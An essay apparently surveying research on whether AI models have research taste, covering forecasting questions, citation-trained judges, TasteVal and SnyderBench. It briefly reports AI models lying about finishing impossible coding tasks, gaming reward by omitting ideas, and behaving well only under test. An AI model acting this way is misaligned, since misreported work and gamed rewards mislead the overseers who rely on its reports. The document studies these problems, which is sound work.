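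One question is about deceptive AI by 2030, and it could resolve yes if a leading laboratory publicly reported that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively. Bowkis and colleagues cite a company report that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing impossible coding tasks, and this report seems to meet the condition. The superforecasters had given a yes an average chance of 32%, and the experts 66%.

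The superforecasters had also said that a yes would, on average, roughly triple their forecasts of extinction. They might reasonably refuse to do that now, because false claims about finished code are much less alarming than what the expert behind the question had in mind. That expert had imagined a deployed system doing something bad and an investigation finding that it wasn't a mistake. The wording made the question easier to resolve by adding an easier way to get a yes, so the answer is now weaker evidence about what worried the expert.

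The earliest question in the full set, due in 2026, has a different problem. It requires at least two of three things: that AI systems have written three published review articles without human help, that they have written three apps in commercial use without human help, and that more than 70% of certain leading mechanical engineers say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI. Verifying that nobody helped to write an article or an app is hard, and someone has to run the survey. Many of the other questions also depend on surveys or expert panels that someone would have to organise. Two questions labelled 2027 have criteria that run until 2030.

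People's views may change for reasons the questions don't capture. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the later survey roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. Of the 15 questions in the study's main ratings, only two would have raised the superforecasters' forecasts by that much on average. Recent events may have changed the two people's minds, or thinking through the scenarios may have made them more worried, in which case they changed their forecasts before learning any of the answers.

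### Questions written by AI systems

AI systems could make much of this work cheaper, and they can already write clear questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to produce a large set of questions for comparing AI forecasters. The agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles and notes on company revenues. They searched the web, drafted 14,073 questions and added precise criteria for deciding the answers. Other agents rated each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an agent would be able to find the answer. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three, which left 1,499 after they removed duplicates.

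An expert forecaster later checked the answers to 100 of these questions and found three that had no valid answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. With so few checked, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. Other experts rated 149 of the questions and judged 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

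The question about Bulgaria's fighters came from this set. Bosse and colleagues treat usefulness for decisions as a secondary aim because it depends on who is deciding. That makes sense for a test of forecasting skill, which needs many questions that better forecasters answer more accurately. The filters therefore provide little evidence about whether AI systems can choose questions worth answering.

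Another of their experiments comes closer. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. One model researched and forecast these, and another saw the results before making the main forecast. The second model's average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of the gain may have come from the extra research, which was done two days later, rather than from the choice of subquestions. Giving the model the same amount of research on randomly chosen subquestions about the same topic would help separate these effects.

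*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small event in 2023 where people scored AI-written questions directly for informativeness. Half the participants wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged cruxes by mutual information, without knowing whether each came from a person or from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative. The test was tiny and the model is now very old, so the result mainly shows that the comparison is possible.

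The scoring also allowed judges to contradict themselves. Suppose a judge starts at 10%, thinks about a crux, and then says 13% whatever the answer is. The judge would learn nothing from the answer, but the formula gives the crux about 1.4% of the maximum score, more than any of the ten popular questions got from the superforecasters. The post defends this by arguing that a crux must be informative if considering it changes someone's mind. That may justify discussing the crux, but it doesn't justify spending money to find the answer. McCaslin and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the fourth probability from the other three.

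AI forecasters let researchers test a question's informativeness against results, not just people's guesses. A researcher could take pairs of questions, one resolving in October and the other in December, and have a model forecast each December question with and without the October answer. Over many pairs, the improvement in the model's Brier score would show how much the October answers had helped, and the researcher could compare this with the improvement the model had predicted.

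Bosse and colleagues' set wouldn't suit this test well, because they tried to make the answers as independent as possible so that each question would add to the statistical evidence. An informative question has to be related to the one it informs. A generator for this test would need to write clusters of related questions and filter out pairs whose criteria overlap. Otherwise, the October question could score well just because its answer settles part of the December question.

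## Whether later papers and experiments can serve as the answer key

Many tests of AI research taste try to score a choice of research by comparing it with what came afterwards, much as a forecast is scored once the outcome is known. They have used four main answer keys: citations, the papers a field published next, the next steps a paper's authors recommended, and the results of experiments. These keys remove the need to rely on expert preferences, which Baig and colleagues used. But a project can lead to follow-up work, or succeed, without having been the best thing to study.

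### Citations

An early test from December 2025 used the speed at which papers gathered citations as its answer key. Its 38 papers, selected from 200 from early 2024, proposed ways of training language models to do mathematics, write code or reason. An AI model summarised each paper's idea without its results, and other models compared the summaries two at a time. The ranking from these comparisons was then checked against the papers' monthly citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that only citations mattered. Every paper already had at least 20 citations, so the test left out the weakest work, as many studies of grant review do.

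Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used a far larger set of 720,341 training pairs, about 83% of them from physics. They paired papers from the same subfield and period, and labelled the one with clearly more citations as the better one. They then trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict from the two titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

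The best version of the judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The judge did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Training also helped when both papers came from the same computer scientist, so the judge wasn't just recognising famous names.

However, an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the judge could see the answer as well as the question. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Scientific Judge on summaries that contained a question, motivation, method and experiment plan but no results. It picked the more cited paper 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the best result among the 23 existing evaluators tested, though the paper's own model, trained on several answer keys, reached 72.4%. The papers in each pair were also very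 close in topic, so the missing results may explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

Scientific Judge also transferred poorly to a different answer key, peer review. Tong and colleagues report that it picked the paper with better reviews 88.5% of the time, but they had paired papers from the top tenth with papers from the bottom tenth. Xin and colleagues paired accepted papers with rejected ones whose average review scores could be as little as half a point lower, and Scientific Judge was right on 51.6% of those pairs.

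Citation counts also depend on how many people later join a topic. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on each of two topics this year, and every paper next year cites ten of this year's papers on its own topic. If the first topic grows to 200 papers next year and the second shrinks to 50, this year's papers will average 20 citations on the first topic and 5 on the second. A judge could predict this difference by knowing which topics are becoming popular, without knowing which questions matter. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues matched papers more closely by topic, so popularity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

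### Training a model to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas in the same form. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's share of wins becomes its reward, so the model gradually learns to write the kinds of ideas that win.

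Scoring ideas with a judge that makes mistakes invites gaming. Suppose an idea's score is its real quality plus an independent error, with equal variance. If someone generates eight ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of its apparent advantage will be error. Training can make this worse, because the generator can learn to write ideas that trigger the judge's recurring errors.

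*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes such gaming in a similar system, where a generator learned to get full marks without supplying an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that its own idea matched the abstract of a real paper well, and gave the reward. In response, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and had several agents deliberate over each verdict.

To check Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues had three larger models vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. The majority chose the trained version's idea over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period. On pairs of published papers, the same vote picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time.

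Using different evaluators makes it less likely that Scientific Thinker had only learned to exploit a quirk of one judge. But the evaluators answered the same question as the judge and may share its weaknesses. The 84.4% accuracy was measured on papers that people had written for other reasons, and accuracy could be much lower on ideas from a model trained to win such comparisons.

Much of the improvement may have little to do with citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citation data, the resulting model still won 73.0% of its comparisons, or 70.5% with the later starting papers. So more than half of the gain over a 50% win rate came from training the generator to score well with an ordinary language model.

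Another concern is that Scientific Judge agreed only 20% of the time with the two experts in Xin and colleagues' comparison, who chose between a human idea and an AI idea in 50 pairs. A score so far below 50% suggests that the judge consistently chose ideas with some feature the experts disliked. If the version that trained Scientific Thinker has the same tendency, the training would have encouraged that feature.

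Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out Scientific Thinker's ideas and suggest that future work implement some of them. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports that a second generator, trained on a different measure of impact, also did better than its untrained version according to every evaluator. This makes it more likely that such training leads models to propose ideas evaluators like more, but it is weak evidence that the research would turn out better.

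### The field's next papers

*IdeaTaste* compares AI-written research proposals with papers later published in the same field. It covers four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). AI agents searched a collection of literature from these areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. *IdeaTaste* then compares these with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

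Two scores measured how well the proposals matched the papers. The first measured how much their citations overlapped. For the second, a language model reduced each abstract to a type of contribution, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. Another model then compared each paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which elements they shared. Rarer matches counted for more, so a shared approach raised the score more than a shared problem.

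Even the human papers scored only about 12% on idea matching when compared with one another, because two groups rarely have the same plan. The agents' scores are therefore reported as a share of this human level. On average, the agents reached 26% of it for citations and 18% for ideas, or a raw idea-matching score of about 2%. Most sets had only 300 proposals, but making some sets as large as the human one still left a large gap. The human papers also had an advantage, because a paper from August 2026 could respond to a result from January that the agents had no access to.

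A higher matching score isn't clearly better. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models tested, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers, 22.5 out of 100 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Vague proposals may be easier to match. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges in an appendix that matching describes what a community chose and doesn't measure merit, but elsewhere it concludes that low matching reflects a deficit in taste.

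They base that conclusion on a review in which eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Only half of the proposals had a counterpart among the papers, so the authors could test whether the other half were good ideas that people had overlooked.

| Average score out of 100 | AI proposals | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, matched | 39.2 | 50.0 |
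| Overall rating, unmatched | 37.9 | 49.0 |
| Expected success, matched | 54.2 | 69.0 |
| Expected success, unmatched | 46.6 | 72.4 |

Reviewers gave matched and unmatched proposals nearly the same overall rating, but they thought the unmatched ones were less likely to succeed. This is some evidence that the agents had not found many neglected opportunities. But the blinding worked poorly, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. They also saw each paper's abstract, and people who read that a method worked will expect it to succeed. Comparing matched with unmatched proposals avoids that second problem, but it relies on only 96 reviews of each kind. Even if most of the unmatched proposals were weak, a few could have been excellent.

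The authors also conclude that agents are better at finding a field's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. When they gave agents topics and let the agents see one another's work, the proposals covered most of the tasks and methods in the human papers on automated research, but only about half of the combinations. Proposals also matched human papers on problems much more often than on approaches, but so did human papers when compared with one another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched papers at roughly 5% to 14% of the human rate on problems, depending on the area, and 3% to 9% on approaches. By this measure, it was poor at both and only modestly better on problems.

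*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a more extreme example of what this kind of key rewards. Jiang limited an AI system to literature from before a cutoff date, then matched its ideas with papers from the next 30 months. Ideas scored higher if the matching papers had more citations or appeared at selective venues. Ideas that an AI judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang suggests that AI judges overvalue novel-sounding ideas that never lead to real research. That may be right, but an idea nobody else had thought of would also score badly on this key, however good it was.

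### The authors' own next steps

Researchers often end a paper by suggesting what to do next, and test designers can use these suggestions as an answer key as soon as the paper comes out. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, took 80 such suggestions from 19 machine-learning papers. Each LLM read a paper's goal, hypotheses and main results, then chose between that paper's suggestion and one from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra showed every pair in both orders.

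The eight models chose the authors' suggestion in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs. They chose the other suggestion in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%, and for the remaining pairs their choice changed with the order. In a pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time.

Trehan and Chopra want to describe what models prefer, and they don't treat the authors' suggestion as the correct answer. They found that the models' preferences were fairly stable. When they changed the wording of the task, models kept about 67% to 80% of their consistent disagreements with the authors. Several models often made the same unusual choice, and in many of these cases they preferred testing an approach at larger scale or in more settings.

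This key is flawed as a test of taste, because always choosing the suggestion more similar to the rest of the paper would match the authors on 80% of the pairs, more than any of the models did. Authors may also list future work to answer a reviewer's complaint, or list work they don't intend to do, so a model that rejects such a suggestion could have better taste than they do.

Another test did something similar with four alignment papers from 2026. Its designers hid every finding except each paper's main one, then asked models to propose up to 64 further experiments. An AI judge counted how many of the hidden experiments the models had proposed.

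| Topic of the paper | Hidden findings | Best single model's average | Recovered by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on its intended rules | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice words put in their mouths | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Effects of early training data on alignment | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only in some conditions | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Scores varied more between papers than between models. Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers. Most of the hidden findings in the last paper concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. Models rarely proposed this technique when given only the main finding.

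A researcher who was building a similar test disputed the method. Relying on the models' own reports, the designers had said that two models remembered one of the papers, but it came out after those models' training data ended. The designers accepted the error and ran a new check, asking models to name each paper's authors from its title. The researcher thought it better to ask what models remembered about each paper's contents. Neither side believed that memory explained the results, and the researcher was more worried about the small samples and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

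They also disagreed about whether papers have enough structure for the test to work. After an interesting first result, researchers can often go in many reasonable directions, so a model that proposes a different one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The critic preferred to score only experiments that somebody would have to run before believing the main claim. That should make the answer key fairer, but the test would then measure study design, since the question and the first result are already fixed. Allowing 64 proposals is also a problem, because a model isn't penalized for listing dozens of poor experiments along with the good ones.

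### Experimental results

An experiment can settle which of two methods works better without anyone's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two jailbreaking methods, and asked them to predict which had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. Each pair was compared within a single published paper, so both ideas had usually been tested under the same conditions.

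Without special training, GPT-4.1 and other models did about as well as chance. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones. On 45 pairs about language models, it got 29 right with help from a literature search, while majority votes of five experts got 22 right. That difference could be due to chance, but the experts' result still suggests that experienced researchers can't easily tell what will work.

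Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. It did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make it favor them. It was also right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished projects. These results make it more likely that the system learned something real about which methods work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards to build a larger set of 11,488 pairs. A small model scored 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The main test used ideas from the same years as the training set, so the model may have learned from papers published after the ideas it was judging. Wen and colleagues avoided this by testing on newer ideas. When Mule and colleagues first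 used rewards alone to train a model to explain its predictions, it learned to game the reward.

Neither test includes many of the ideas that researchers tried and never published. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, dealt with this by paying people to carry out ideas whether or not they looked promising. They randomly assigned 43 researchers either an idea from a person or one from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished work on the same 10-point scales that other reviewers had used for the original ideas.

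| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lost their lead once people had tried them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, though the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Even their novelty scores fell, which is surprising because an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. The human ideas kept their novelty scores, so the later reviewers probably weren't just harsher. It seems more likely that the first reviewers had overlooked something about the AI ideas, or that disappointing results affected the later reviewers' opinions of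 everything else.

Early ratings were mostly weakly correlated with later ones. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. This is some of the most direct evidence about predictive validity, because people carried out ideas with low ratings as well as high ones. But the sample was small, the projects were modest, and unreliable reviews at either stage would weaken the correlation. The AI system is also now very old, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the drop in its ratings.

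### What the keys reward

Judging a choice of question by citations and later papers measures how closely it resembles what other people did. This would be a good measure of taste if a field usually worked on the right questions, but a researcher with unusually good taste should sometimes disagree with the field. Suppose nearly everyone in alignment studies how to stop jailbreaks, while the greater danger is that models behave well only when they recognise a test. A proposal about jailbreaks would match more papers than one about recognising tests, which might match none.

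Using later papers as the answer key could become circular as AI systems do more research. *IdeaTaste* notes that AI models helped write some of the 2026 papers. If agents choose a growing share of a field's projects, a test based on the field's next papers will increasingly reward models for agreeing with other models.

Experimental results avoid this circularity, but judging ideas by them favors ideas that work. Wen and colleagues' system predicts which of two methods will perform better, once someone else has chosen the goal and the benchmarks. A method can win by a wide margin on a benchmark that nobody should care about. The most useful experiment may also be one that fails, for example if a company learns from it, before relying on a sabotage monitor, that the monitor misses most sabotage.

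Choosing experiments by their chance of success can also lead a team to spend its budget on experiments with predictable outcomes, the waste that Kanke warns about. A reliable predictor could be more useful for finding experiments whose outcome is uncertain and whose possible results would lead to different decisions.

### A key for alignment questions

The four keys become available at very different times.

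| Answer key | Typical delay | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' next steps | None once the paper is out | The choice matches the authors' suggestion |
| Experimental results | Hours to months | The method works on the chosen measure |
| The field's next papers | Eight months to two and a half years | Other researchers made a similar choice |
| Citations | One to two years, often longer | Many people built on similar work, or at least mentioned it |

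For alignment, experimental results seem the most promising place to start, but the answer key should record whether an answer was useful to someone rather than which method performed best. For example, before anyone starts work, the team whose defences against prompt injection fail on new attacks could list 20 questions, have people and AI models rank them, and write down which answers would change its defences. Agents would then study all 20, including the lowest-ranked. Afterwards, the team would check which answers had changed its defences and whether the new defences worked better against attacks that appeared later.

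Small experiments could produce their first results within weeks, and projects like those of Si and colleagues could do so after three or four months. The last step, waiting for new attacks, might take another six months, but it matters because a wrong answer can also change a decision. Even so, the test would favour questions this team knew how to use and miss any good question that nobody put on the list.

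Questions about future systems need a different answer key. Researchers could rank questions about today's models, answer them, and repeat the studies when the next generation comes out. A question would score well if its answer still held, or if the change in its answer helped developers anticipate a problem. With new models arriving every few months, this could provide some feedback within a year. But it would test only how well findings carry over from one generation to the next. No earlier generation can supply the answer key for the first system that people are unable to correct.

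## Whether choosing questions is a different ability from answering them

A laboratory with a good way to score choices of research question would still want to know whether the researchers who choose best are also the ones who answer best. If they are, it can let its best experimenters set the agenda and judge AI agents by how well they answer questions, which is much easier to measure. If choosing is a separate ability, an agent that answers questions superbly could still spend its budget on poor ones, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

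Noise can make scores for choosing and answering questions differ and correlate weakly, even if both measure the same ability. If their errors are independent, two measures of one ability should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if scores for choosing have a reliability of 0.3, roughly that of a single grant reviewer, and scores for answering have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation would be √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.49. To show that the abilities are separate, a study needs a correlation clearly below the value expected for a single ability, or people or models that are reliably good at one and bad at the other.

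### Art students

In *The Creative Vision* (1976), the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi made the best-known attempt to measure how people find problems. They brought 31 male art students in Chicago, one at a time, into a studio with two tables, one empty and one holding 27 objects. Each student picked some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew a still life. Nobody told him what the drawing should be about, so he had to set his own problem.

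The researchers recorded how many objects a student handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his selection was. They also recorded how long he took to settle on the drawing's final structure, and whether he changed things along the way. Established artists and critics then rated the drawings. Students who explored more before they started made drawings that the judges rated more original, with a correlation of about 0.5. Exploration correlated more weakly with craftsmanship.

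We would expect that pattern if finding a problem and executing a drawing were separate abilities. But with 31 students, the difference between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi also followed the students' careers. Problem-finding scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with success as an artist about seven years after the test, and the relationship was still positive but modest after eighteen years. The sample is tiny, so the first follow-up is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.6.

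The measure also gives higher scores for exploring, which isn't the same as choosing well. On Polanyi's account, an expert might see at once which three objects would make a good drawing, but a student who did this would get a low score. Handling many objects could also be a sign of patience or enthusiasm, which would help with every part of an artist's work.

Later research found a weaker relationship. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek, Cramond and Runco, 2020) combined about 40 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the two. This doesn't tell us much about whether choosing questions and answering them are separate abilities, because creativity isn't the same as skill at answering. In many creativity tests, people list unusual ideas, which is close to what they do in some tests of problem finding.

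Giving the same people both kinds of task allows a more useful comparison. Okuda, Runco and Berger (1991), in *Creativity and the Finding and Solving of Real-World Problems*, asked schoolchildren to think of problems they might face and also to suggest solutions to problems the researchers gave them. The children's scores on thinking of problems predicted how many creative activities they reported doing better than their scores on suggesting solutions did. That is some evidence of a separate ability, at least in children. But listing problems at school is very different from deciding which of several sensible research questions deserves a year's work.

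### What a scientist's citations can separate

Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied real scientific careers in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). They counted the citations that physicists' papers received in their first ten years, and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any one of their papers, from the first to the last. They explained this with a simple model:

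citations = *Q* × *p*

Here *Q* is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. The luck factor, *p*, changes with every paper and comes from the same distribution for everyone. With equal luck, a scientist whose *Q* is 4 gets twice the citations of one whose *Q* is 2. In the physics data, *Q* accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between papers in the logarithm of citations, and luck accounted for the rest.

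The model estimates *Q* from a scientist's average citations, so *Q* includes everything about the scientist that stays constant, not only taste. Suppose a paper's impact is the value of its question, times the quality of the work, times luck. A physicist who chooses questions of value 4 and does work of quality 1 then has the same *Q*, 4, as one who chooses questions of value 1 and does work of quality 4. However many more papers they published, their *Q* would not reveal the difference. Fame, a rich laboratory and a crowded subfield also raise *Q*.

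The luck factor also includes some taste. If a physicist alternates between excellent and poor questions, the model assigns them a middling *Q* and counts the swings as luck. So the small share for *Q* doesn't show that choosing well matters little.

There is some evidence that scientists' impact depends on what they choose to work on at different times. Lu Liu, Dashun Wang and colleagues found in 2018 that a scientist's most successful papers tend to cluster in "hot streaks", which a constant *Q* with independent luck wouldn't produce. In 2021 they reported that streaks often begin when a scientist who has been exploring varied topics starts to concentrate on one. Technical skill presumably changes little in those few years, so this suggests that the choice of topic matters. However, a scientist might concentrate on a topic because it has already started to go well.

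### TasteVal

Nobody can make two scientists equally skilled at carrying out experiments, but researchers can do something similar with AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, published in October 2026, so that one fixed agent carries out every experiment and only the choice of experiments varies.

They wrote eight tasks in AI research and keep the details secret, but they describe one they didn't use. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score measures how well the model predicts other text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share, without filtering, as a baseline for later ideas.

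The person or model under test, called the Researcher, writes a description of each experiment. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. A separate AI monitor checks each description before the Coder sees it, since a vague request would leave the Coder to make research decisions. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total.

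For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn first paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. The best human attempt at each task served as the expert baseline.

The main score, the *compute multiplier*, measures how much computing time good choices save. It compares two attempts at the final score of the weaker one:

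compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget, and the stronger one only the time it took to first reach the weaker one's final score. The multiplier is 2 if the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 of its 40 hours, and 0.25 if the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours. The final figure is a geometric mean over runs and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. For models far below human level, Jaffe and Sherburn make the comparison in steps, through intermediate models, because otherwise all models that never matched the expert's first attempt would get the same score.

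The best of the 20 models, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because multipliers often vary widely between tasks. Comparing the average of a model's runs with the best human attempt favours the experts, but the models had unlimited time to think between experiments without using up their computing budget. The Coder may also follow instructions from a related model more easily than those from a person.

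The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models have become much quicker at finding good solutions. The quality of their final solutions relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign that this growth is speeding up.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have held models back, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests the split doesn't distort the scores much, but it doesn't show that designing experiments and coding are separate abilities, because Opus 4.8 did both in either setup.

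### What TasteVal leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn say that they don't measure how well models pick problems worth solving. They measure two of the three parts of answering a question and hold the third, carrying out the study, fixed.

Skill seems uneven even within those two. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much a result varied when they reran the same experiment, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model can therefore have good ideas for experiments and still be worse than people at telling whether an idea worked.

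They also withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the Researcher had to decide what progress would look like, which is closer to choosing a question. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so we don't know whether people's performance would have fallen as much.

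If experimental taste were quite separate from other abilities, we would expect some models to be excellent in general but have poor taste. TasteVal gives little sign of that. Among the leading models of each period, the multiplier closely follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, though it has risen faster per point on the index since December 2025. This doesn't strongly support the idea of a single ability, because almost any two skills will rise together as companies release better models. A better test would be whether models with similar general scores have multipliers that differ by more than chance.

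The unmeasured parts of taste, including choosing problems, matter for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how quickly AI could speed up its own development. They assumed that these parts improve with general capability at the same rate as the part they measured. On this and other assumptions, the chance that better taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rises from 51% to 88%. They describe the calculation as a naive extrapolation. If choosing problems is a separate ability that improves more slowly, 88% is too high.

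### Better designs for disputed questions

SnyderBench, a November 2026 test by Hall and Myers, compares AI proposals with James Snyder's papers and scores the questions separately from the designs. Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, and each model wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. The graders were AI models and PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well.

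Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. From January 2026, new models proposed natural experiments, which use events outside the researcher's control to make the groups more comparable. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test.

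The results for questions were quite different. 杨 reports that no model from before 2026 and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. Astra 6.1 and 6.2 did worse than some less capable models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder.

The best designers are among the weaker choosers, which is consistent with separate abilities, but the human graders' disagreement about questions could produce much of the gap. Suppose a model's proposals are truly better than Snyder's in 90% of pairs, on both design and question. If graders identify the better design 90% of the time, the model will win 82% of the design comparisons. If they identify the better question only 55% of the time, it will win only 54% of the question comparisons.

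Random errors can't push a score below 50%, though, so they don't explain why graders found many of the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. The graders could also have shared a preference despite their lack of agreement. Two graders who each prefer Snyder's question in 60% of pairs, but otherwise choose independently, will agree on only 52% of the pairs, yet their preference would show up clearly in an average over many pairs.

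The comparison may also have been harder for a model to win on questions than on designs, even if the model were equally good at both. Hall and Myers used Snyder's highly cited papers, so his questions had already proved interesting to other political scientists. Many of the papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of research have risen since, which makes his designs easier to beat. His designs also had to work with real data, while a model only had to describe a convincing study.

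Hall and Myers also suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a meaningful target. People might value a question partly because a person came up with it. That seems unlikely to explain these scores, because the graders didn't know which proposals came from models, though they may sometimes have guessed.

The scores for individual models are also imprecise. With about 14 usable proposals per model, a few lucky or unlucky topics could move a score by ten percentage points or more, so it's risky to read much into Astra 6.2 ranking below weaker models, or into Fable 5.1's success, which its successor Fable 5.2 didn't repeat.

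*IdeaTaste* found the opposite pattern, with agents closer to human researchers on broad directions than on concrete approaches. The two results don't really conflict, because the studies use different standards. An agent can cover the directions a field is about to take, which *IdeaTaste* rewards, without being able to tell which is most worth taking. It can also write a convincing design that no other researcher happens to use. If which skill looks stronger depends on how we score them, neither study has yet established that models are better at one than the other.

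The same caution applies to TASTE. Several models that are very good at coding scored near chance on it, but the researchers whose verdicts served as answers also often disagreed with one another. SnyderBench provides the best hint so far that models can be strong at design and weak at choosing questions. To get good evidence of this, Hall and Myers would need graders who agree about questions, or enough graders to make the average verdict reliable.

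### The next step in a research session

Researchers also choose what to do next while they work, and Anthropic tested Claude models on such choices in a study it published in June 2026. From sessions between January and March in which its staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it selected 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before correcting course. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

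Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic stresses that this isn't a fair comparison of people and models, since it chose moments when the human had room to improve.

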